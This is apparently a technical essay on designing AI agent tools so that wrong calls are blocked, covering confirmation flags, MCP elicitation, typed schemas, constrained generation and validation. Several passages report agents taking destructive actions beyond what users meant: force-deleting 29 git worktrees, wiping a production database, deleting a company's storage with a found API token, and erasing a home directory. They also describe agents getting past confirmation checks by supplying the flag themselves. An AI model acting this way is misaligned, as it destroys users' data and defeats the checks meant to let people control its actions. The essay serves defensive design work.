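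Each hint also applies to a whole tool rather than to a particular call. A tool that runs database commands therefore has the same annotation whether it reads a table, which is harmless, or drops one, which destroys data. If the client asks for confirmation every time, users will mostly be approving harmless reads. The protocol's interest group on annotations plans to consider whether some annotations should depend on the particular call.

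### Confirmations that the model can fill in itself

Many tools refuse a destructive command unless the caller adds an argument such as `confirm: true` or `--force`. Designers disagree about whether this protects anything when the caller is a model.

Grafana Labs' *Get observability in the terminal, for you and your agents* describes gcx, a command-line tool that requires explicit confirmation of destructive operations "to reduce agent mistakes". sysdesign-wiki's *Destructive operation confirmation as agent guardrail* makes the fullest case for the practice. It argues that an agent can't run a destructive command by accident if it has to decide to add a flag, that the flag appears in the transcript, where a reviewer can find it, and that the requirement takes almost no work to build. It also acknowledges that the safeguard fails if an agent is set to confirm everything.

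A confirmation argument looks like a control on the two-part test, because the check runs before the effect and nothing happens if the model ignores the refusal. But a model is unlikely to ignore it. The CLI Agent Spec recommends that the refusal identify the missing flag, and an agent that reads this will probably add the flag and try again. In openapi-mcp's *Safety Features*, the first attempt to delete something returns the message "This action is irreversible. Proceed?" and the caller proceeds by repeating the call with `__confirmed` set to true. The second call doesn't show whether a person saw the question.

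Shingo's control device stops the operation until someone corrects the error. A model can get past a tool's rejection without correcting the error, so it makes sense to consider what each check requires the model to do. If a booking tool rejects a date in the past, the model has to supply a different date, but if a deletion tool asks for `confirm: true`, the model can add it and still name the wrong database.

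The argument can still catch an error where the model misunderstands what a command does. The CLI Agent Spec gives the example of a command called `reset`, which might restore some settings or wipe a database. If a model assumed that the command restores settings, a refusal explaining that it wipes a database might stop the model from going ahead. The refusal doesn't help if the model intends to delete a database but has picked the wrong one. The argument is therefore a warning that the model has to answer, and a designer should expect it to be about as effective as other warnings.

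Simple confirmation prompts are of limited help to people too. In the hospital trial of wrong-patient orders, a one-click confirmation reduced errors much less than retyping the patient's details. An argument in which the model must supply a fact, such as the number of records it expects to delete, is stronger than `confirm: true` because the tool can check that number against the real one.

*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes how an agent can take an override that was justified in one case and apply it to others. Git, the version control program, lets a developer keep several working copies of a project, called worktrees. It won't remove one that contains uncommitted changes unless the command includes `--force`. Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove a single stale worktree whose directory was already gone, which required `--force`. When the agent then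 offered to clean up the worktrees he no longer needed, Gaubert answered "Yeah go ahead," expecting it to pick out the stale ones. The agent instead ran a loop that applied `--force` to all 29, destroying the uncommitted work in them.

Git's check tested for exactly the condition that mattered, but the agent included the override from the start of the loop, so the check could not block anything. Claude Code had also displayed its commands for approval, but Gaubert had been approving them without reading them because the agent had been reliable for weeks. A separate override for each worktree, naming the changes it would discard, would have been harder to put in a loop.

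Cappylab recognizes that a single argument is too weak, because a runaway agent could guess it, so its tools have two requirements. The operator has to switch off dry-run mode when starting the software, and the agent has to pass `__confirm: true` with each call. If either is missing, the tool returns a preview instead of acting. This protects a deployment that the operator meant to keep in dry-run mode. Once the operator has turned on real execution, however, the only confirmation still required for each call is the one the agent supplies.

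A stronger design keeps the confirmation out of the arguments the model writes. Mistral AI's software can hold a tool call as pending until the application's code confirms or rejects it. The application can ask a person or apply its own rule.

The Model Context Protocol offers servers a comparable method, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out step by step:

1. The client sends the call, for example to delete customer 4127.
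2. The server does not delete anything. It returns a question for the user, together with a block of data that records the state of the request.
3. The client puts the question to the user.
4. The client sends the call again, with the user's answer and the unaltered block of data.
5. The server checks both and then deletes the customer or declines.

Someone could try to reuse an old approval, so the specification advises servers to include in the block of data the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the important arguments (a short code computed from them), all protected against tampering. If a later call names customer 4128, the digest won't match and the server should refuse. These measures don't stop someone from using the same approval twice before it expires, so a server that must accept each approval only once has to enforce that itself.

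The documentation of django-stateless-mcp, a library for building such servers, pairs this kind of question with the destructive hint, explaining that "annotations are hints, this elicitation is the enforcement". It advises developers to treat any response other than an explicit acceptance as a no.

This improves on `confirm: true` because keeping the confirmation away from the model stops it from approving its own call. But the server still relies on the client. It can't verify who answered, and a carelessly written client could accept every question automatically. A person can also approve without reading, as Gaubert did.

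### The cost of rejecting correct calls

Designers would always choose rejection over flagging if it had no drawbacks. Quality Training Portal's *Approaches to Mistake-Proofing* puts forced control first wherever it is possible, but bases the next choice on the cost of stopping the line. For an agent, the main corresponding drawback is that a check can reject correct calls by mistake.

The earlier formula valued a check at *p* × *q* × *L* per call (the error rate, the share of errors caught, and the loss per uncaught error). Three more quantities are needed to compare rejecting with warning. Let *h* be the share of caught errors that the agent would correct after a warning alone, *r* the share of correct calls that the check wrongly stops, and *C* the cost of each wrongly stopped call. If a warning on a correct call costs nothing, rejecting is better when

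*p* × *q* × (1 − *h*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *C*

Suppose that one call in 1,000 is wrong, the check catches half of the errors, and the agent would heed 60% of warnings. Rejection would also block 2% of correct calls, and releasing each one would cost $5 of someone's time. Rejection then costs about 10 cents per call, so it is better than a warning only if an error does more than about $500 of damage.

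The cost *C* varies widely. If a check rejects a call only because of its date format, the agent can rewrite the date and retry for perhaps a cent, which lowers the threshold from $500 to $1. Stopping an agent for a moment usually costs much less than stopping a production line, so Shingo's economic justification for only warning should apply less often to software. It applies mainly when a correct call, once rejected, can go through only with a person's help.

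False alarms can also make the check less effective. In 1,000 calls, it stops about 20 correct ones and catches half an error on average, so a reviewer sees about 40 false alarms for each real error. After a few weeks, the reviewer may well release every stopped call without reading it, and the check will then catch much less than half of the errors. Making the rule more precise would help more than asking the reviewer to concentrate.

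Designers can estimate *r* before they enforce a rule. DevOpsCube, a newsletter for infrastructure engineers, suggests introducing a new Kubernetes policy with Warn to see which requests violate it. Someone still has to sort the violations into real errors and correct calls. Wrong calls go through during the trial, so a trial suits reversible actions better than permanent ones.

Another way to limit the burden of checks is to check fewer operations. *Confirmation and Safety*, a design document for gcx, calls for a confirmation prompt before deletions of remote resources and before bulk overwrites. It rules out prompts for uploads that are safe to repeat, downloads that git can reverse, and changes to settings that the user can undo. These exemptions resemble Shingo's first exception, since the harm in those cases is slight.

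A tool can sometimes accept a call but postpone the damage. Grout calls this decoupling, giving the example of a delete button that only moves a file to the recycling bin. Railway adopted this approach for its API after an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API call the agent used took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported in April 2026, and now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

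A delay doesn't reject any calls, so correct deletions go ahead without a prompt. Like the ten-minute hold on outgoing email, it only gives someone time to find the error. If nobody looks within 48 hours, the data is still deleted.

The tool also has to report the delay clearly. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway user meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. Railway had emailed a restoration link, but an agent working through the API might never see that email. An agent that received a result such as "scheduled for deletion on 14 May at 09:00; you can restore it until then" would know that the call had worked and that it could still reverse it.

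## Designing arguments so that a wrong call cannot be written

When a call is rejected, the agent needs at least one retry, and it may get that wrong too. Designers can avoid some rejections by choosing arguments that make the wrong call impossible to write. A well-designed schema accepts only arguments of the right form, just as guide pins, one of Shingo's contact devices, accept only parts of the right shape.

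A schema can give each argument a type, which is the set of values the argument may take. An integer type allows 5 but not "five", and an enum (short for enumerated type) allows only the values on a short list, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit" for a weather tool. Types prevent wrong calls only if other software enforces them, either while the model writes the call or when the call arrives.

### Two switches for one light

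OpenAI uses the function `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)` as an example of what to avoid. A boolean (`bool`) is either true or false, so the model can write four different calls:

| `on` | `off` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | Turn the light on |
| false | true | Turn the light off |
| true | true | None |
| false | false | None |

Suppose the model sets both `on` and `off` to true. The light goes on if the programmer's code tests `on` first and off if it tests `off` first, and nobody sees an error in either case.

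OpenAI recommends "enums and object structure to prevent invalid states". Here, a single argument with two allowed values is enough:

`"state": {"type": "string", "enum": ["on", "off"]}`

The model can now write only two calls, and both are valid. The benefit grows quickly with the number of arguments, because *n* booleans allow 2ⁿ combinations. A tool with five booleans accepts 32 combinations, and if only six make sense, its code must handle the other 26.

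Having fewer arguments isn't always better, though. A function that reversed the light's state would need no arguments, so nobody could write a malformed call to it. But if the light came on and the reply got lost, an agent that retried would turn the light off. With `state` set to "on", a retry leaves the light on.

Programmers call the general rule "make illegal states unrepresentable". An illegal state is a combination of values that a program can store but that makes no sense in the situation it describes. The phrase comes from Yaron Minsky, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street's *Effective ML* lists it among the lessons of a guest lecture he gave at Northeastern and Harvard on the ML family of programming languages. Minsky (2011) later posted videos of a similar lecture. The list also includes "Make common errors obvious", so his advice covers both halves of the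 definition of poka-yoke.

### Fields that depend on one another

Illegal states are harder to remove when one field determines whether another makes sense. In F# for fun and profit's *Designing with types*, a business requires every contact to have an email address or a postal address. Making both fields mandatory excludes contacts who have given only an email address, but making both optional allows a contact with neither. *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* calls this the usual example and gives the solution as a union, a type whose values take one of several listed forms: in this case, email only, postal address only, or both.

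A refund tool has the same problem. Suppose a shop allows its agent to refund a whole order, refund particular items at the price the customer paid, or make a goodwill payment of a fixed amount. A programmer might first write this, where a question mark means that the model may omit the argument:

```ts
refund(order_id: string, full: boolean,
       amount_cents?: number, item_ids?: string[])
```

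Apart from the order number, the arguments allow eight combinations, because `full` can be true or false and each of the two optional arguments can be present or absent. Only three of these correspond to a refund the shop offers. If the model sets `full` to true and `amount_cents` to 500 on an $80 order, the tool could reasonably pay out either $80 or $5.

A union lists the three refunds directly:

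```ts
type Refund =
  | { kind: "whole_order" }
  | { kind: "items", item_ids: string[] }
  | { kind: "goodwill", amount_cents: number }
```

The whole-order form has no place for an amount, and the goodwill form can't do without one. In the schema that the model receives, each form becomes an object such as this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "kind": { "const": "goodwill" },
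    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["kind", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The complete schema puts three of these objects under the keyword `anyOf`, so the arguments must match at least one. All three must set `additionalProperties` to false. JSON Schema allows extra fields by default, so a whole-order refund with an amount of 500 would otherwise pass. Developers who generate schemas from code should check the output, because OpenAI warns that its conversion helpers don't support every feature.

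The union can't check whether the items belong to the order, or whether the goodwill payment is larger than the original bill. Wayne's *Constructive vs Predicative Data* distinguishes between structuring data so that a bad value can't exist and testing data with a predicate, a function that returns true or false. In Wayne's example, a user has a list of favorite people and a list of blocked people, and nobody should be on both. Keeping two lists requires a test for overlap, which a single table that marks each person as either "favorite" or "blocked" makes unnecessary. The refund tool needs a test for the goodwill limit because the limit depends on the order.

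### Parsing the call before acting on it

A test helps only if every code path to the payment runs it. *Parse, don't validate* (King, 2019) explains how a programmer can arrange this.

King describes a program that reads a list of directories from its settings, checks that the list isn't empty, and then passes on the same ordinary list. Later code that takes the first directory must allow for an empty list again. If someone removes the original check, the case it was meant to rule out can occur. A parser makes the same check but returns a different type, a non-empty list, and the later code accepts only that type. Removing the check then prevents the program from compiling, so the programmer finds out before running it.

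For refunds, the two functions could look like this:

```ts
function parseRefund(args: unknown, order: Order): CheckedRefund
function pay(refund: CheckedRefund): Receipt
```

`parseRefund` compares the items and the amount with the order, and either fails or returns a `CheckedRefund`. If no other code can create a `CheckedRefund`, a colleague who later adds another code path to `pay` can't leave out the check by accident.

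The parser should also finish before the tool issues any refunds. King warns against "shotgun parsing", a term from security research for code that scatters its checks through the processing. A tool that checks and refunds items one at a time might refund two before it finds that the third belongs to another order. If the agent responds to the error by correcting the third item and resending the whole list, the customer gets the first two refunds twice.

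### Leaving an argument out

The `Refund` type contains no order number, although the original function asked for one. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, the customer has already chosen an order from a menu, so the refund function becomes `submit_refund()`, with no parameters. It works as follows:

1. The customer selects order 1041, and the application stores the number.
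2. The model calls `submit_refund()`.
3. The application's code adds 1041 and passes the request to the payment service.

The model can't mistype the number or confuse it with another order's number in the conversation. The same method works for a logged-in customer's identity. If a tool takes the identity from the login rather than from an argument, the model can't use that tool to look up someone else's orders.

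However, the application's information can go out of date. A customer might select an order for a kettle and then write, "Actually, I meant the lamp." If the application still has the kettle stored, `submit_refund()` refunds the kettle even if the model interpreted the message correctly, because the model has no argument in which to name the lamp. A designer who removes an argument should therefore give the agent another way to change the selection, such as a tool that reopens the menu, and include the selected order in the tool's description or results so that a mismatch is visible.

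### Identifiers issued by the system

Some arguments have to stay because only the request establishes their value, such as which customer an employee means when asking a support agent to close Maria Lopez's account. If three customers have that name, a tool that accepts a name as free text could close the wrong account. It is safer to give the agent one tool that searches by name and returns a list of customer identifiers with addresses, and another that takes one of those identifiers and closes the account. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends naming such an argument `user_id` instead of `user`, which could also mean a name or an email address.

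Many systems use UUIDs as identifiers. These are long strings of letters and digits that are effectively unique. Anthropic found that replacing them with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from zero, made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks because it invented fewer identifiers. The guide doesn't include figures for this.

Short numeric IDs are riskier than UUIDs for destructive tools, though. If customers are numbered from 0 to 9,999 and the model writes 412 instead of 413 in a call to close an account, it closes the wrong customer's account. A garbled UUID almost certainly matches no customer, so the service rejects the call. An identifier such as `lopez-boston-413` is a reasonable compromise, because the model can read it and an error in the number alone probably produces an identifier that doesn't exist.

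When an argument has only a few valid values, the application can list them in an enum. For a customer with three recent orders, the refund tool's order argument could accept only those three order numbers. An enum of 10,000 customers isn't practical, because OpenAI counts tool definitions against the model's context limit and bills them as input.

### From relative to absolute file paths

The best-known example of poka-yoke in a tool for agents changed an argument's form but not its type. Developers at Anthropic were building an agent for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems from software projects on GitHub, and gave it tools that accepted relative file paths. What a relative path refers to depends on the current directory. If the agent is in `/repo`, `config/settings.py` means `/repo/config/settings.py`. After the agent moves to `/repo/docs`, the same text means `/repo/docs/config/settings.py`.

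The model made mistakes with relative paths after it had moved out of the project's root directory. The developers changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and lead to the same location whatever directory the model is in. They reported in December 2024 that the model then used the tool "flawlessly".

That remark is the only evidence. The developers didn't publish error counts from before and after the change, and later models may handle relative paths better. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to more than files. The meaning of a relative path depends on an earlier action that the model has to remember, and so does the meaning of a command to delete "the selected row" or restart "the current server". Naming the row or server in the call removes that dependence.

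`submit_refund()` also depends on an earlier selection, but the application's code stored the order number and will reliably supply it. The SWE-bench agent had to keep track of its directory itself.

Anthropic's developers also advised against formats that require bookkeeping. In a diff, a standard format for describing edits to a file, the model has to write how many lines will change before writing the new lines. A tool that accepts the old text and its replacement doesn't require this count, so the model can't get it wrong.

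### A production database in place of a test one

In July 2026, an agent destroyed a live database by passing it as an argument meant for a disposable one. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) reported the details for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

While reworking pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database changes called migrations. To compare the planned structure with the existing one, it ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as `--shadow-database-url`.

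A shadow database is a scratch copy that Prisma empties before replaying all of a project's past migrations in it. The command therefore wiped the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. According to Antipov, the reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* gives the same cause and notes that the developer had granted the agent access to production.

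The two kinds of database played very different roles, but Prisma accepted both as connection strings (lines of text containing an address and a password), so a production string could be used wherever a test string could. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, quotes the documentation's warning against using the same value for both databases. The word "shadow" in the argument's name was also a warning, but neither warning could stop the command.

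Distinct types could have done so. For example:

```ts
function createScratchDatabase(): ScratchDatabase
function diffMigrations(main: Database,
                        scratch: ScratchDatabase): Plan
```

Here the only way to get a `ScratchDatabase` is to have the tool create one. Since an agent writes its arguments as text, the tool could return an identifier such as `scratch_7f3a` and record each one it issues. It would refuse any identifier not on record, including the production database's, even if the agent put `scratch_` in front of it.

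The record matters more than the prefix, because if a developer can paste any address into a settings field and label it "scratch", the type only reflects what the developer believed. Madden explains that Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow this, so their customers supply one by hand. The label is least reliable in that situation. A tool could still protect the database by refusing to empty any database it hadn't previously marked as disposable.

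Prisma has since removed the argument. Madden writes that Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two versions of the intended structure, without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database to specify. It also has no reset command. This is the company's description of its own product, but the design rules out the July call. An agent that holds the production password could still connect directly and delete the tables.

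### A well-formed call on the wrong object

Types can't catch a valid but wrong call, such as turning off a light that the user wanted on, but a designer can reduce the number of possible wrong calls by using information from outside the model. Suppose a shop has 10,000 open orders. A free-text argument accepts any string. Checking it against the order table leaves 10,000 possibilities, and limiting it to the logged-in customer's orders might leave three. Only having the customer select the order from a menu leaves one. Without the login and the menu selection, no schema could distinguish the right order from the other 9,999.

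Distinct types have a similar limit because they separate only the categories the designer thought of. With the functions above, an agent can't empty a production database by mistake, but it can empty a colleague's scratch database, which has the same type as its own. The same problem arises with file deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* concerns an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Both are directories, so requiring an absolute path wouldn't have distinguished them. A cleanup tool that accepted only temporary directories it had created itself would have rejected the home directory.

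The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 also began with a mix-up between environments. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in staging, a test version of the company's software, when it deleted storage that belonged to the live database. A tool that accepted only staging storage could have blocked the deletion. But the agent had found an API token, a key that gives software access to a service, so it may have been able to delete the storage without such a tool.

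### What stricter arguments cost

Strict types can exclude legitimate requests that the designer didn't foresee. Goedecke argues in *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful* that code should be more flexible than the model of the business behind it. *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* also acknowledges that programs tend to drift away from this style as the business they describe gets messier.

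The refund tool would soon have this problem. Suppose a customer is owed only the shipping fee, which isn't a whole-order refund, an item refund, or goodwill. The agent will probably choose goodwill because the amount comes out right, but the shop's accounts will then record a gift instead of a billing error. The strict schema has turned a case that someone should have looked at into a valid but wrong call. Adding a fourth form, `{ kind: "needs_review", explanation: string }`, would give the agent an accurate option when none of the others fit.

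Goedecke's objection seems weaker for a tool's arguments than for a database. Changing a database's structure means dealing with the records already stored in it. An application usually sends its tool definitions with each request, so the model can use a new form of refund as soon as the developer adds it.

Strict arguments can also increase the number of tools. Instead of a union, the shop could offer `refund_order`, `refund_items` and `pay_goodwill`. Each would have a short schema, and the shop could require approval only for goodwill payments. But the agent could still choose the wrong tool, just as it could choose the wrong form in a union. Anthropic warns that too many tools, or overlapping ones, can distract agents from efficient strategies. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion and advises developers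 to measure performance with different numbers.

Merging tools can offset some of the growth. Anthropic suggests one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it, instead of separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. Without merging, splitting quickly multiplies the number of tools. A company with 12 actions, each in three forms and for both test and production, would need 72 tools. If the harness connects each session to only one environment, the agent sees 36, and using a union for the three forms reduces that to 12.

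## Enforcing the form of a call: constrained generation, validation and error messages

Software can enforce the refund tool's schema while the model writes the call (constrained generation) or after the call is complete (validation). In poka-yoke terms, both are control devices that use the contact method.

### Masking forbidden tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service picks one token according to those probabilities. Constrained generation puts a filter in between:

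1. Before the model starts writing, the service compiles the schema into a grammar, which specifies the tokens that may come next at each point. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a study of electronic circuits designed by language models, describes the grammar as a finite-state machine.
2. At each step, the service masks the tokens that the grammar forbids by setting their probabilities to zero.
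3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token and moves to the next point in the grammar.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the rescaled probability of an allowed token is *p*(*t*) divided by the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose a company gives its agent a `reset_database` tool whose `environment` argument accepts only "staging" and "test". A user asks the agent to reset the live website's database. For simplicity, assume each value is a single token.

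| Value | Model's probability | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| production | 0.6 | 0 |
| staging | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| test | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

The schema prevents the agent from resetting the production database, as intended. But if the agent calls the tool, the mask turns the forbidden call into a valid one that wipes either staging or test, and the user asked for neither.

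Real values often take several tokens, which can distort the odds further. Suppose the schema forbids `prod-eu` but allows `prod-test` and `staging`, and the model's probabilities for the three are 0.57, 0.03 and 0.40. Rescaling the probabilities of the two allowed values would give `staging` a 93% chance. But the service masks one token at a time, and it has to allow "prod" as a first token because `prod-test` begins with it. The model writes "prod" 60% of the time and can then only continue with "-test", so it chooses `prod-test` in 60% of calls instead of the original 3%. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) lists several methods for correcting this distortion. A designer can also reduce it by choosing values that begin with different tokens.

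### An option for when nothing fits

The schema should include a way for the model to report that no permitted value is right, such as an extra value "none_of_these". The `needs_review` form does this for the refund tool. OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema, so they may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in such cases.

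A model may still choose a tool when none fits, even if the grammar allows it to answer "None". Lee tested three small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 that none could. The grammar allowed the ten tool names and "None". With one-line answers in English, the grammar raised the smallest model's rate of choosing the right tool from 16.5% to 43.0%, but lowered its rate of correctly answering "None" from 59.0% to 35.5%. The largest model's rate of correct "None" answers fell less, from 57.0% to 48.2%.

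In Korean, the grammar raised the smallest model's rate of correct "None" answers from 44.0% to 63.5%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the grammar mostly fixed the format of the answers. Across the experiment, it corrected 698 answers that should have been "None", and 545 of those had been unreadable without it.

Models also make unnecessary calls in other tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 348 tasks for which no listed tool was suitable. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool anyway on 41% of them, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 37%.

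A designer could instead let the grammar accept "production" and have the tool reject it. The model would then write its most likely value, and the tool could return an error explaining that it never resets production. The agent could pass this on to the user, and the log would record the attempt, whereas masking leaves no such record. It therefore seems best to use masking for rules of form, such as requiring a date in a date field, and rejection for values that are well formed but not allowed.

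### A maximum that becomes a description

Developers have to switch constrained generation on. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, they do this for Claude by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. The tool name and arguments in Claude's calls should then match the definition. Otherwise, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers might receive the text "two" or "2" instead of the number 2.

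But services support different parts of JSON Schema. OpenAI's API can enforce minimums, maximums, text patterns and the number of items in a list, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic's can enforce types, enums and required fields, but not numerical limits or text length. The refund schema shown earlier sets a minimum of 1 cent, so Anthropic's API would reject it in strict mode. OpenAI's would accept the minimum but not a union at the top level of the schema, so the three forms of refund would have to go inside a field, such as `refund`.

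Suppose the shop limits goodwill payments to $50. Its application asks Claude for a refund decision as a structured reply, using a schema with `"maximum": 5000`, and pays the amount in the reply. The developer calls Claude through one of Anthropic's SDKs (software development kits), which are libraries of ready-made code. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, as it stood in October 2026, explains what most SDK helpers do with a limit that the API doesn't support:

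1. The helper removes `maximum` from the schema.
2. It adds `{maximum: 5000}` to the field's description, where the model can read it.
3. It sends the simplified schema to the API, which allows any whole number.
4. If it is a helper that validates responses, it checks the reply against the original schema.

The fourth step determines whether the limit still works. Suppose a customer complains about an $80 order and the model decides to refund it in full.

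| How the developer sends the schema | What happens to a payment of 8,000 cents | Role of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| To OpenAI, with a model that isn't fine-tuned | The model can't write it | Control |
| To Anthropic, unchanged | The API rejects the schema, so the model writes nothing | None until the developer changes the schema |
| To Anthropic, through a helper that validates | The model can write it, but the helper catches it | Control, if the application pays only validated amounts |
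| To Anthropic, through a helper that doesn't validate | The application pays it | Warning |

In the last case, the limit has changed from a control to a warning, and the change is easy to miss. In TypeScript, a developer gets validation by using `zodOutputFormat()` with the SDK's `parse()` function but not by using `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()`, even though the developer's code includes the same maximum either way.

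The documentation describes these helpers for structured replies, but strict tools have the same unsupported features. Moving a maximum from a tool's schema to its description by hand would weaken the limit in the same way. The safest remedy is to check the amount in the code that makes the payment, as `parseRefund` could, because that check works with any model and any SDK. For a small range, the developer can list the values in an enum, as Anthropic does in a flight search tool that accepts from 1 to 10 passengers.

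Some errors of form can get past strict mode too. Anthropic warns that an enum value may come back with different capitalization, so a case-sensitive comparison could fail to match it. A reply that reaches its length limit may also be incomplete, so the harness should check why the model stopped before running any tool call.

Anthropic also limits how much a developer can enforce in one request, to 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that use unions. A company with 36 tools in a session couldn't make them all strict unless it merged them, for example into 12 tools with one union each. If it kept them separate, it could follow Anthropic's recommendation to reserve strict mode for the tools where a badly formed call would cause real problems.

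### Correct form and correct content

Constrained generation can improve a model's calls only if the model sometimes gets the form wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured its effect on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote every call in a valid format, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

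The circuit study found a similar limit. Only three of GPT-4o mini's circuits (2.0%) broke the schema, one of them by including a relay. A grammar would have kept the word "relay" out of the design, but the user still wouldn't have had a relay. A grammar also couldn't have detected a missing ground connection or a shorted power source, because these faults depend on how the components connect.

Enforcing a format can lower the accuracy of weak models. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a strict answer format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that fitted the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. These were small models answering mostly arithmetic and tracking questions, and the format allowed only the answer, so the result may not apply to an agent that can reason before it writes a call.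 Still, it shows why developers shouldn't assume that fewer format errors mean fewer errors overall.

### The Schema First pilot

Showing a model a schema is different from enforcing one. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, March 2026) reports a pilot study that tested the effect of showing one. The model received descriptions of the same tools either in prose or as JSON Schemas, both generated from one specification so that neither contained more information. In a third condition, it received the schemas plus structured diagnostics, which are error messages that identify the faulty field. The tasks involved finding and fixing software faults using logs, settings and code.

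The model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters. The experiment tested every combination of eight tasks, three random seeds, three conditions and four step limits, for a total of 288 runs. Of these, 12 timed out and 276 received scores.

| Mean per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
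| Valid but unproductive calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schemas reduced invalid calls by about 30%, but valid, unproductive calls more than tripled. The combined total was 6.32 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The schemas apparently helped the model write valid calls but not choose useful ones.

The only model tested was tiny and never completed a task, so the pilot couldn't show whether schemas help an agent succeed. The diagnostics made no difference, but a model this small may be unable to use an error message that a larger one would understand.

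Current models make far fewer errors choosing tools when the tools have familiar names. Qi and colleagues tested four recent models on about 1,000 requests, with extended reasoning turned off. With the original tool names, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong or nonexistent tool 3.9% of the time. The researchers then renamed the correct tool but kept its description, changing `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup`, for example. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rose to 19.6%, and the other three models' rates rose from 4.9–8.6% to 25.6–31.4%.

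Strict mode would stop a model from calling a tool by a name that no longer exists. The published error rates combine these calls with calls to the wrong existing tool, so we can't tell how many errors strict mode would prevent. Some of the blocked calls would presumably become calls to another tool on the list. A designer can avoid some of these errors by giving tools conventional names.

### An edit command that discarded broken code

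A validator can also test what a call would produce. SWE-agent, a coding agent that researchers at Princeton released in 2024, had an edit command that checked the file's syntax after every change. If an edit introduced an error, such as a missing bracket, the command discarded the edit and showed the model the error, the code as it would have looked, and the original code.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested the syntax check on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from the SWE-bench test. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of the problems (54) with the check and 15.0% (45) without it. With no special edit command, it solved 10.3%. The nine-problem difference between having the check and not having it is small enough that chance could explain some of it. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

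The design is still a good example of a control device, because the model could get past the check only by writing code with valid syntax. However, an edit that deleted the wrong function would have passed if the checker found no errors in the remaining code.

### What helps a model correct a rejected call

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, compared several ways to give a model a second attempt at a call. They changed the tools in two benchmarks by renaming arguments, leaving outdated examples in the descriptions, and adding similar tools as distractors. When Qwen3.5 9B wrote an invalid call, their software could send it a repair prompt. The table shows the share of correct calls on 200 BFCL tasks and on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, which spreads the necessary information across a conversation.

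| What the model received for a second attempt | BFCL | DICE-BENCH |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| The same prompt again | 61.0% | 72.7% |
| A notice that the call was invalid, with the names of the tools | 62.5% | 75.3% |
| The specific errors, the invalid call and a summary of the tool | 79.5% | 81.3% |

The researchers conclude that the specific error messages made the difference. That is plausible, but the last condition changed several things, including forcing the model to call a particular tool on the second attempt where the hosting service allowed it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the whole repair procedure than for the error messages alone.

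The plain retry did poorly because the model ran at temperature 0, where the same prompt produces nearly the same output each time. The earlier calculation about retries assumed the same odds of success on every attempt, so it would be too optimistic for an agent that runs this way and gets no new information.

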